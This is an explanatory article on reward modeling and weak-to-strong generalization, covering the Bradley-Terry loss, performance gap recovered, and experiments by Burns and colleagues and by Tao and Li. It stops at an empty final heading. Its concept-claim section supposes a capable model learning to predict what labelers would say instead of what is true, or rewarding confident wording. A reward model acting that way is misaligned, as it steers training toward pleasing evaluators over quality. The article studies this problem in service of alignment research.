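# Can a reward model be more accurate than the preference labels it was trained on?

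## What is a reward model, and when does it exceed its labels?

A reward model is a language model modified to take a prompt and a response and output a single score instead of text. A higher score is supposed to mean a better response. Developers train the model on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response tends to score higher.

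Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but they still use RLHF for tasks where quality is hard to write down as a rule.

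During the last step, the reward model scores text that the language model has just written and no person has judged. Its errors on this text directly affect the language model's training, and some of those errors come from the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expect the labels to get worse as AI systems improve, because people cannot reliably judge, say, a million lines of very complicated code. They asked whether a capable model trained on flawed labels could become more accurate than the labels, and found that reward models could, by a little.

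### How comparisons become a score

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, converts the activations at the final token into one number for every item in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine which token comes next. To make a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a scoring head. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives the matrix's size as $d_{\text{model}} \times |V|$ and the scoring head's as $d_{\text{model}} \times 1$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the list of activations and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the response.

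The recipe works for large models with little change. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA researchers added a linear head to a 72-billion-parameter model and trained it for one pass over the human comparisons, because longer training gave worse results.

A single score per response has to account for judgments about pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, statisticians first developed for matches between players. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ for prompt $x$:

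$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one, the loss on that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

When both responses score the same, the probability is one half and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If the preferred response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1 - \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, which is 0.12 when the preferred response leads by two points and 0.88 when it trails by two. So the pairs where the model and the label disagree affect the weights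 most, including pairs where the label is wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, and a single score means nothing on its own. Sun argues that for the later reinforcement learning, a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, whatever the size of the gaps. Accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model, also depends only on ranking. It is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

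### Strict and loose readouts

A readout is a simple function, usually linear, that turns a model's internal activations into an output. The scoring head is an example. The term has a strict and a loose sense, and what an experiment can prove depends heavily on which sense applies.

In the strict use, training freezes the pretrained network and changes only the head. For example, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a frozen language model over each response, takes the activations at the final token and fits a linear head that estimates whether the response meets a written criterion. It then uses the estimates from a head fitted on only 450 responses as the reward in reinforcement learning. *OR Else* (2026) only comes close to the strict use. It also freezes the network, but its head is a small neural network with about a million parameters,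 which can compute combinations that no weighted sum could.

In the loose use, training changes the whole network along with the head. Burns and colleagues finetuned their models this way. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA, a kind of finetuning that uses less compute and adds a restricted update to the network's weights. In both cases, the head reads activations that training on the preference labels has changed.

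If a strict readout predicts preferences well, the network already represented the distinction before it was trained on any preference labels, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A finetuned model that does equally well doesn't show this, because the finetuning may have created the distinction. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent who did what to whom in a sentence, uses the performance gap between a frozen and a finetuned model to measure how much was left to learn after pretraining.

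The gap can be large. On a set of language tasks with correct labels, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy on average from linear heads on frozen activations and 82% from finetuning. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports something similar for images. A head on a frozen image generator already predicted a good deal about which pictures people prefer, and finetuning the generator as well added between 5.3 and 9.5 percentage points. (That head had some 10 million parameters, so it was not a strict linear readout either.)

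These gaps are hard to interpret because finetuning might create a new distinction, or it might untangle an existing one or move it from an earlier layer to where the head can use it. A poor strict readout is therefore only weak evidence that the pretrained model lacked the distinction.

Most experiments on reward models that exceed their labels don't freeze the underlying network. Burns and colleagues repeated part of their work with frozen networks and saw broadly the same pattern, but they used language tasks rather than preference data.

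### Three models and one ratio

To test whether a model is more accurate than its labels, an experimenter needs flawed labels and a way to identify the flaws. Burns and colleagues get both with a three-model design, in which a small model supplies the labels in place of a fallible human.

The weak supervisor is a small model trained on gold labels, which are the labels the experiment treats as correct. In preference data, these are usually human judgments, which contain errors too. Burns and colleagues train the supervisor on half of their comparisons and use its predictions on the other half, including its mistakes, as the weak labels.

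The strong student is a larger pretrained model that learns only from the weak labels. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on gold labels, and it indicates how well the student might have done. Le and colleagues use the same setup with open models, for example a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter one as student.

Weak labels are usually probabilities. If the supervisor's scores imply a probability $q$ that response $a$ is better, and the student's scores imply $p$, the student's loss on that pair is

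$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Some experiments harden the labels first. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), whichever response the weak model scores higher simply counts as the preferred one. Fitting the student to weak labels with the ordinary loss and no correction is what this literature means by naive training.

A student that minimized this objective perfectly, on new pairs as well as old ones, would copy its supervisor's errors too, so any gain in accuracy comes from failing to copy some of them. EleutherAI, a research group that ran the experiment on open models, concludes that the gain depends on the student not being too good at its training task. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that, with enough data, naive training should lead the student to simply imitate its supervisor.

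All three models then face the same held-out pairs, and the experimenter checks their rankings against gold labels. The supervisor's accuracy there is a fair estimate of the accuracy of the weak labels, because it produced those labels on pairs it had not trained on either. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the three accuracies into one number:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

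A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0. One that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

If, for example, the weak supervisor ranks 60% of test pairs correctly, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, then PGR is $(61 - 60)/(70 - 60) = 0.1$. The student has exceeded its labels, but has achieved only a tenth of the possible improvement. Burns and colleagues usually recovered about this fraction when they trained reward models naively. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain from a single run of that size would be weak evidence that the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

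PGR is also misleading when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, because the denominator is then close to zero. Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5%, meaning the student's gain was about fifteen times the gap between supervisor and ceiling. That gap was tiny, so the high PGR isn't evidence of a large gain. In such cases, the plain difference in accuracy is more useful.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

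"The student beat its labels" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The weakest of these claims, the accuracy claim, is that the student agrees with the gold labels on held-out pairs more often than the weak labels do. A PGR reliably above 0 establishes this, at least for that dataset and to the extent that its gold labels are correct.

The pretraining claim adds that the student did better because of what it had learned before it saw any preference label. Burns and colleagues expect a gain because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so the supervisor only has to elicit what the model already knows. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own rules of thumb than for the true task, but the student starts with a higher prior on the true task. Alternatively, if the errors in the labels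 are random, a learner can average them out, and in principle a network with no pretraining could do so too. A positive PGR alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

The concept claim is that the head reads out the concept the labelers meant. Many other concepts would agree with that one on most pairs. An especially similar concept to "the better response" is "the response a labeler would mark as better", which differs only where labelers make mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that the method could fail this way, with a very capable model learning to predict what people would say instead of what is true.

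The concept claim matters most to anyone who hopes to aim an AI system at human values. They hope that a pretrained model already represents something close to what people mean by, for instance, honesty, and that imperfect human labels are enough to identify it. Burns and colleagues list a version of this among the assumptions of their alignment plan, but they don't treat it as valid by default. If the head reads out a neighboring concept instead, reinforcement learning will tend to push the language model toward the responses where the two concepts differ.

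The accuracy claim can be true when the concept claim is false. Suppose the weak labels are right on 60% of pairs, and the better response is the more confidently worded one in 65% of pairs. A student whose head reads out confident wording will score 65%. If the ceiling is 70%, its PGR is 0.5, a very good result for a reward model, even though it has learned nothing about which response is better. The pretraining claim might still be true of this student, since the pretrained language model could already have represented confident wording.

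Heads do learn the wrong distinction in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, describes an example outside the weak-to-strong design. The researchers trained a head on pairs in which a model had written the worse caption, and the head learned to tell human authors from models. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, its preferences tended to contradict the correct labels.

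## How much did the first experiments on reward models recover?

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues reported a weak-to-strong experiment on the private collection of human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The students nearly always ranked responses more accurately than their supervisors, but they usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues tried four ways to raise that figure. Two had no effect on preference data, one helped, and one helped only because it used gold labels that a real application wouldn't have.

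### The ChatGPT comparisons

Each record contains a conversation ending with a user message, several candidate replies, and a labeler's judgment of which reply in a pair is better. The weak labels are probabilities, so the student learns which reply the supervisor scored higher and by how much. For example, if the supervisor scores one reply 0.4 points higher than the other, its label gives that reply a 0.60 probability of being better.

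Supervisors and students were both base models, meaning models straight from pretraining that nobody had yet trained to follow instructions. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but they vary enormously in size. Across all its tasks, the study covers seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. (When Burns and colleagues write of a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, they mean a small model from this family and not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.)

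Burns and colleagues initialized the scoring head of each reward model with the unembedding weights of an arbitrary token. They then finetuned the model for one full pass over the data, in batches of 220, without stopping early. On the language benchmarks, they did stop early, at the point where the student agreed best with weak labels on held-out examples, so the two sets of results are not perfectly comparable.

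Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows reward model training, so their experiment shows how well the reward models rank pairs of replies, but not what a language model would learn from the scores.

### About a tenth of the gap

With naive training, PGR on the ChatGPT comparisons was usually around 10%. It almost never passed 20%, even when the student had used only a little more compute than its supervisor.

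This is a very small gain in accuracy. Burns and colleagues plot their naive reward-model results on a scale from 60% to 72%, so the gap between any supervisor and ceiling on that chart is at most 12 points. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap is at most 1.2 points more accurate than its supervisor, which means it ranks about one more pair in a hundred correctly.

The gain is small, but its consistency is evidence that it is real. If the students were no more accurate than their supervisors, about half should have scored lower, and hardly any did. This evidence isn't conclusive, because several students shared each supervisor, so their results are not independent. Still, the students in these data seem to have been slightly more accurate than their supervisors.

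PGR was much higher on the language benchmarks, which are 22 public datasets on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment that Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move in a position, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size.

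The effect of student size also differed between tasks. Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on the language benchmarks, as expected if they were drawing on knowledge from pretraining, but a smaller share on chess. On the ChatGPT comparisons, the share hardly changed with size. The students' accuracy also stayed nearly flat, while models of the same sizes trained on gold labels kept improving as they grew. Naive training on weak labels therefore drew out little of whatever the larger models had learned about good replies in pretraining.

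PGR can also hide a failure, because it doesn't include the student model's performance before training. On chess, finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse than the base model. Burns and colleagues report this baseline for chess, and they compare finetuning with prompting on seven language tasks. They give no such baseline for the ChatGPT comparisons, so their results don't show how well the larger base models could have ranked the replies with prompting alone.

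### Going through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strong student. Before these experiments, alignment researchers had proposed that people could align a model only slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next.

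Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. This clearly helped on chess. Under naive training, accuracy had leveled off when the student was much larger than the supervisor, but with bootstrapping it kept rising as the student grew. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped slightly on the language benchmarks and did not help on reward models.

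They attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the jump. On chess, PGR was high for small jumps and low for large ones, so several small jumps work better than one large one. On reward models, PGR was about the same for small and large jumps.

But a constant PGR would still predict some gain from bootstrapping. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 62%, the ceilings for three successively larger models are 65%, 68% and 71%, and each model recovers 10% of the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling. Training the largest model directly on the original supervisor's labels gives 62.9%. Training the three models in sequence, each on the previous one's labels, gives 62.3%, then 62.9%, then 63.7%, which is almost twice the gain. Preliminary experiments might easily have missed that 0.8-point difference. Or the intermediate models' labels may have been worse for training than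 their accuracy suggests. The usual 10% comes from supervisors trained on gold labels, whereas an intermediate model is trained on weak labels and may pass on mistakes that the next model easily copies. The published results don't settle which of these happened.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

The confidence loss had the largest effect of any method in the paper, but that effect was not on reward models. Naive training pulls the student toward the weak label on every example, including those where the student was right and the label was wrong. The confidence loss adds a second term that pulls the student toward its own current prediction.

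Write $\text{CE}(p, q)$ for the ordinary loss of naive training, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the weak label. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, q) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat{p}), \qquad \hat{p} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the student's prediction, rounded to a definite answer. Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples land on each side, which keeps the student from drifting toward one answer for every example. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so at the start the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels.

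Because CE is linear in its second argument, the two terms combine into one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(p,\ (1-\alpha)q + \alpha\hat{p}\big).$$

The student in effect fits a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's probability is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's own answer is rounded to 1. Naive training pulls the student toward 0.3, which is the opposite answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$, so the student can keep its answer with a little less confidence. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is 0.825, and training moves the student slightly further from the supervisor's answer.

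On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues describe datasets on which a supervisor with around 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%. The method did slightly worse than naive training for small students, and it failed on a few of the 22 datasets. EleutherAI later got a weaker result with open models on 21 language datasets. Of the several modifications it tested, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

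When OpenAI announced the research, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", but they gave no reason. One possible reason is that the second term of the loss strengthens the student's answer whether or not that answer is right, so it helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with its supervisor. That is plausible on a benchmark where a strong model can reach 90%. On the ChatGPT comparisons, even the best models trained on gold labels got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, and a naively trained student did worse. Many of the disagreements that the loss reinforced may therefore have been the student's own mistakes.

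### Training on the replies without the labels

The method that did help, which Burns and colleagues call generative finetuning, uses no preference labels. Before any reward-model training, they finetuned the base models to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including every candidate reply, good or bad. This is the same next-token training as in pretraining, but on text relevant to the task.

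In the version published in 2024, Burns and colleagues explain why they expected further training on relevant text to work. They suspect that naive training does badly on reward models because a base model may not represent the comparison between two replies "saliently", meaning in a form that training can easily draw out. The extra text might make the comparison more salient. They cite an earlier finding that language models trained on online reviews learn to represent clearly whether a review is positive or negative, without being given labels for this.

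Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved the models trained on gold labels, so Burns and colleagues compared the students with gold-label models that had received the same extra finetuning. Otherwise, part of the increase would have come from better models rather than better use of the weak labels.

Only the students in this comparison had received generative finetuning, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after finetuning the supervisors in the same way, and PGR still rose.

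A second concern is that the student could have learned about quality from the text of the replies. People or stronger models wrote some of them, so the student was reading better answers than it could have produced itself. The labels themselves couldn't leak, because the student trained on both the preferred and the rejected replies. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the concern and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

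The evidence also covers a limited range of models. The chart for generative finetuning only includes students with up to about 1% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues checked their results against gold labels many times while developing their methods, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end to guard against overtuning. That safeguard doesn't cover this result, because the students on the chart are much smaller than GPT-4.

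Even so, this is the most encouraging of the reward-model results. Burns and colleagues note that developers normally build a reward model on a model that has already learned from demonstrations of good behavior, not directly on a base model. The naive experiment skipped that step, so its 10% figure probably understates what ordinary reward-model training would recover from the same labels. With generative finetuning in place of the skipped step, the rough figures add up to a PGR of 20 to 30%.

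The gain could mean that the base model already represented a useful distinction in a form that was hard to access, but it is equally consistent with the extra text having taught the model something new about assistant replies.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Burns and colleagues also tracked the students' accuracy on gold labels during training. It usually rose until the end when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the single pass through the data.

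The students got worse on pairs outside the training data even though they saw each comparison only once. They must have been learning something general about how the supervisor makes mistakes, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly. The curves suggest that a student first learns what the weak labels have in common with the gold labels, and later the errors peculiar to its supervisor. The finished students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is another sign that they had copied errors.

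If accuracy peaks partway through training, an obvious remedy is to stop there. Burns and colleagues tested how much this could help by picking the step in each run with the highest accuracy on gold labels. PGR was typically about 5 percentage points higher at that step than at the end of training. They call this cheating because it uses gold labels, which are supposed to be unavailable in the experiment.

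Even these 5 points may be an overestimate. They correspond to at most 0.6 points of accuracy, because the gap itself is at most 12 points. Each measurement along the curve contains some noise, so the highest one will tend to lie above its true value. Burns and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote.

A usable method would have to find the peak without gold labels. On the language benchmarks, the researchers tried stopping where agreement with held-out weak labels was highest, but PGR was about 10 points lower than when they used gold labels to choose the stopping point. This is unsurprising, since a student's agreement with its supervisor may keep rising after it begins to copy the supervisor's errors. They also tried several standard techniques that make it harder for a model to fit its labels exactly, including stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, but none gave a significant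 improvement.

More weak labels might not help either. When a listener asked after the talk, Burns and colleagues said that more data can sometimes lower PGR through the same overfitting.

Combining generative finetuning with stopping at the best step raised PGR on the ChatGPT comparisons to approximately 30 to 40%, which Burns and colleagues consider competitive with their results on language and chess. This is the highest figure they report for reward models, but no developer could have obtained it without gold labels. It is better read as an estimate of what a student could recover if there were a reliable way to stop training in time.

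### What Burns and colleagues concluded about RLHF

In the December 2023 version, Burns and colleagues conclude that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the published version. If naive training recovers only a tenth of the gap, a reward model trained on people's judgments of superhuman work would be only slightly more accurate than those people, even if the underlying model could do far better.

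The experiment supports this only by analogy, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons the analogy could be too favorable. Their student models had no special training in predicting a smaller model's outputs, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. That would make it easier for them to copy the errors in human labels. The students' pretraining data also included a great deal of human writing, and so human-level work on many of the tasks. A superhuman model can't be pretrained on superhuman work in the same way, and its knowledge might be harder to draw out.

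Other features of the experiment suggest the opposite. The headline figure comes from base models without the usual preparation, and the one method that prepared them recovered two to three times as much. I would therefore put less weight on that figure than on the finding that a large gap remained under every method that didn't use gold labels.

Burns and colleagues list as an open question why reward models did poorly compared with the language benchmarks. In the talk they said that they had some ideas but didn't really understand it. They suspect that base models don't represent the comparison task saliently, and the success of generative finetuning gives this some support. The benchmarks may also have been unusually easy. They are public, and Burns and colleagues think the pretraining data probably included questions much like some of them, which is less likely for a private set of comparisons.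 Differences in when training stopped may explain a little of the contrast, but the effects of early stopping that they measured are too small to explain most of it.

Work published in 2026 reports much higher recovery in other setups.

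## What does a score against human labels measure?

Burns and colleagues tested their reward models against human choices, so a reward model that judged a pair correctly when the labelers had not would be marked wrong. The experiment can therefore show that a reward model is more accurate than the small model that supervised it, but not that it is more accurate than people. How badly the labelers' errors distort the results depends on whether those errors are random.

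### Random errors shrink accuracy but leave PGR alone

Suppose labelers choose the wrong response on a fraction $e$ of the test pairs, with no pattern to their mistakes. A model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

With $e = 0.25$, true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% become 60%, 65% and 70%. A perfect model would score only 75%.

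Random errors in the test labels don't change PGR. The added $e$ cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another, and the factor $1-2e$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If those three accuracies belong to the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, PGR is 10/20 without the errors and 5/10 with them. Such errors therefore can't explain why naive training recovered only about 10% of the gap on the ChatGPT comparisons.

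Label errors do make PGR harder to measure. At $e = 0.25$, a true gain of two points shows up as one point, while the sampling noise stays about the same, so an experimenter needs roughly four times as many test pairs to detect it. The formula also takes the three models as given. In practice, the ceiling model is trained on labels from the same people, and cleaner labels might have produced a higher ceiling, in which case the student would have recovered a smaller share of the possible gain.

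We can estimate the labelers' error rate from how often they agree. Two labelers who err independently at rate $e$ agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That gives $e \approx 0.16$, so a perfect model would score about 84% against one of these labelers. If the ChatGPT labelers had a similar error rate, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 60% would have a true accuracy of 65%, and one measured at 72% would have a true accuracy of 83%.

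This estimate wrongly assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Their agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

Labelers make more errors on hard pairs, so a score against their labels understates improvement more on those pairs than on easy ones. If labelers err on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones, a ten-point gain in true accuracy raises the measured score by nine points on the easy pairs but only one on the hard pairs. If the student improves mostly on hard pairs while the ceiling model's advantage is mostly on easy ones, the measured PGR will be too low.

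### Shared errors can move PGR either way

If many labelers make the same mistake, a model can learn it from their labels. The strong ceiling model is trained on those labels, so it learns the mistake, which is then marked correct on the test because the test labels contain it too.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 pairs, the labelers choose the better response on 80. On the other 20, they choose a response with an error they reliably overlook, so the gold label is wrong. The table shows how often four imaginary models agree with the labels and how often they choose the better response.

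| Model | Agrees with label on the 80 correctly labeled pairs | Agrees with label on the 20 mislabeled pairs | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 48 | 12 | 60% | 56% |
| Strong ceiling | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |
| Student A | 60 | 8 | 68% | 72% |
| Student B | 54 | 18 | 72% | 56% |

Student A has a measured PGR of 0.4, but its PGR on the intended concept is $(72-56)/(68-56) = 1.33$, which is above the ceiling. Student B's measured PGR is 0.6 only because it has become better at repeating the labelers' oversight. It is no better than its supervisor at finding the better response. An experimenter with only the gold labels would prefer student B.

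The numbers are deliberately extreme. Labelers do share biases, including a preference for long or flattering answers, but measuring their effect on PGR requires labels more accurate than the gold ones.

### How reward models compare with a single labeler

One way to judge a reward model's score is to compare it with the score another labeler would get. If the model agrees with labelers as often as they agree with each other, and the errors of the model and the labelers are all independent, the model is as accurate as one of the labelers.

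Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison for a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves, and at least three labelers judged each of some other pairs, so their judgments could be combined. The figures below are for pairs of summaries written by one small model.

| Judge | Agreement with a labeler | Agreement with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
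| One labeler | 68.6% | 77.7% |
| Reward model | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Several labelers combined | 74.4% | 84.4% |

The standard errors are about 2 to 4 points, so the reward model's small leads over one labeler could easily be due to chance. Several labelers combined did better than either. On news articles, the reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%), even though it had trained only on Reddit posts.

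Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy depends on whose labels it learned from. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers agreed with each other. For the group left out, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Nearly three percentage points of the 72.4% therefore seem to come from the habits of particular labelers. A fellow labeler would have predicted the new group's choices better than the model. The test would not reveal mistakes that all five groups shared.

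The InstructGPT team also hired a separate set of labelers who supplied no training data and took no screening test. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labelers did. Their higher agreement doesn't show that they were more accurate, because they may have shared a bias or judged easier pairs. Like the screened labelers, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from.

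These reward models roughly matched a single labeler but didn't clearly exceed one. They are small by current standards, and a larger model might do better. But even clearly beating individual labelers at predicting the majority would be a fairly modest achievement.

Suppose each labeler agrees with the majority on 75% of pairs and disagrees on the rest because of mistakes and personal tastes that other labelers don't share. A model trained on one label per pair, from many people, can't predict those disagreements, so it tends to learn what most people would say. If it predicts the majority on 85% of pairs, it is more accurate than the labels it learned from. This gain is useful because developers often collect only one label per pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually did this so they could label more pairs.

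However, a developer could get the same gain by paying more people to label each pair. If labelers err independently on 25% of pairs, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time, which is about as accurate as the model in this example, and a vote of five is right 90% of the time. Where most people make the same mistake, a model that perfectly predicts the majority label makes it too.

The summarization data suggest that much of the disagreement was specific to individual labelers. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and about 78% would be expected if their errors were fully independent. But the researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them, so an error that both groups made would count as a correct answer. The researchers agreed with each other only 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the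 comparison, and reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected oversights or just led people to conform.

Disagreement between annotators is also useful in training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Its method trains a reward model to score two responses further apart when the annotators agreed about them. Averaged over 30 runs, this raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Replacing the agreement data with random rankings gave no such benefit on that benchmark. Using the annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement between annotators is evidence of how much to trust a label, and a dataset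 with one label per pair doesn't include it.

### When a small model disagrees with people

Tao and Li (2024) argue in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* that accuracy against human preferences is a questionable measure because the preferences are so noisy. They looked instead at what a language model writes after training.

Tao and Li used a public dataset from Anthropic with about 100,000 training comparisons, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels for part of the data, then used it to label the rest. They trained larger models on that second part twice, once with the small model's labels and once with the human labels. For this they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favor the preferred responses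 without a separate reward model. They graded the trained models' outputs by the score of an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold reward.

The small model's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Yet a 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on the small model's labels had an average gold reward of 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the same student trained on human labels. Tao and Li repeated this with five other random splits of the data and got averages of 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the result is best read as a tie. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, each won about half the time.

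Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted the human choice, but this did almost no harm. The reason seems to be that the human choice was, on average, only slightly better in the pairs where the small model and the labelers disagreed. It led by an average of 0.36 points of gold reward in those pairs, compared with 2.27 in the pairs where they agreed. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the disputed pairs. When asked ten times which response was better, it gave its more common answer 66% of the time on those pairs and 84% on the others. (The lowest possible figure is 50%.) In one disputed pair, where neither choice is clearly an error, a user asks which vegetables are healthiest. The labeler preferred a reply that asked what the user meant by health benefits, and the small model preferred one that suggested kale and broccoli.

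Tao and Li also reversed the same share of human labels at random. Removing the reversed labels from the training data raised the student's gold reward by 0.66 points, whereas removing the small model's disagreements lowered it by 0.06.

In 44.3% of the disagreements, the small model's choice had the higher gold reward. Tao and Li take this as evidence that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment. Across the whole dataset, the small model was right and the labeler wrong on about 17% of pairs, and the reverse was true on about 22%, so by this measure human labels are still better by 4 or 5 points. Scoring the small model against the human labels would make the difference look like 39 points, because every disagreement would count as the model's error.

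The gold reward also makes errors, so the formula for noisy labels applies to it. It agreed with the labelers in 55.7% of disagreements. If it errs at random on a quarter of these close pairs, the labelers were right in about 61% of them. The gold reward and the small model could also share a bias that people don't have. Tao and Li found the same pattern with two other reward models as graders, so a quirk of one grader is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out a bias common to many reward models.

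Tao and Li's measure may also be too coarse to detect differences in label quality. Labels from OPT-125M, two larger models and GPT-4 all produced students of similar quality. A student trained only on the disputed pairs, where every label was the opposite of the human choice, gained 1.79 points over the untrained model. Before DPO, they finetuned each student on the text of the chosen replies, so some of that gain could come from imitating assistant replies of any kind.

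The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small models judge better than people, and better evidence that many human labels on close pairs carry little information about quality. A reward model that loses points on those pairs may be just as useful for training.

### Tests with answers that can be checked

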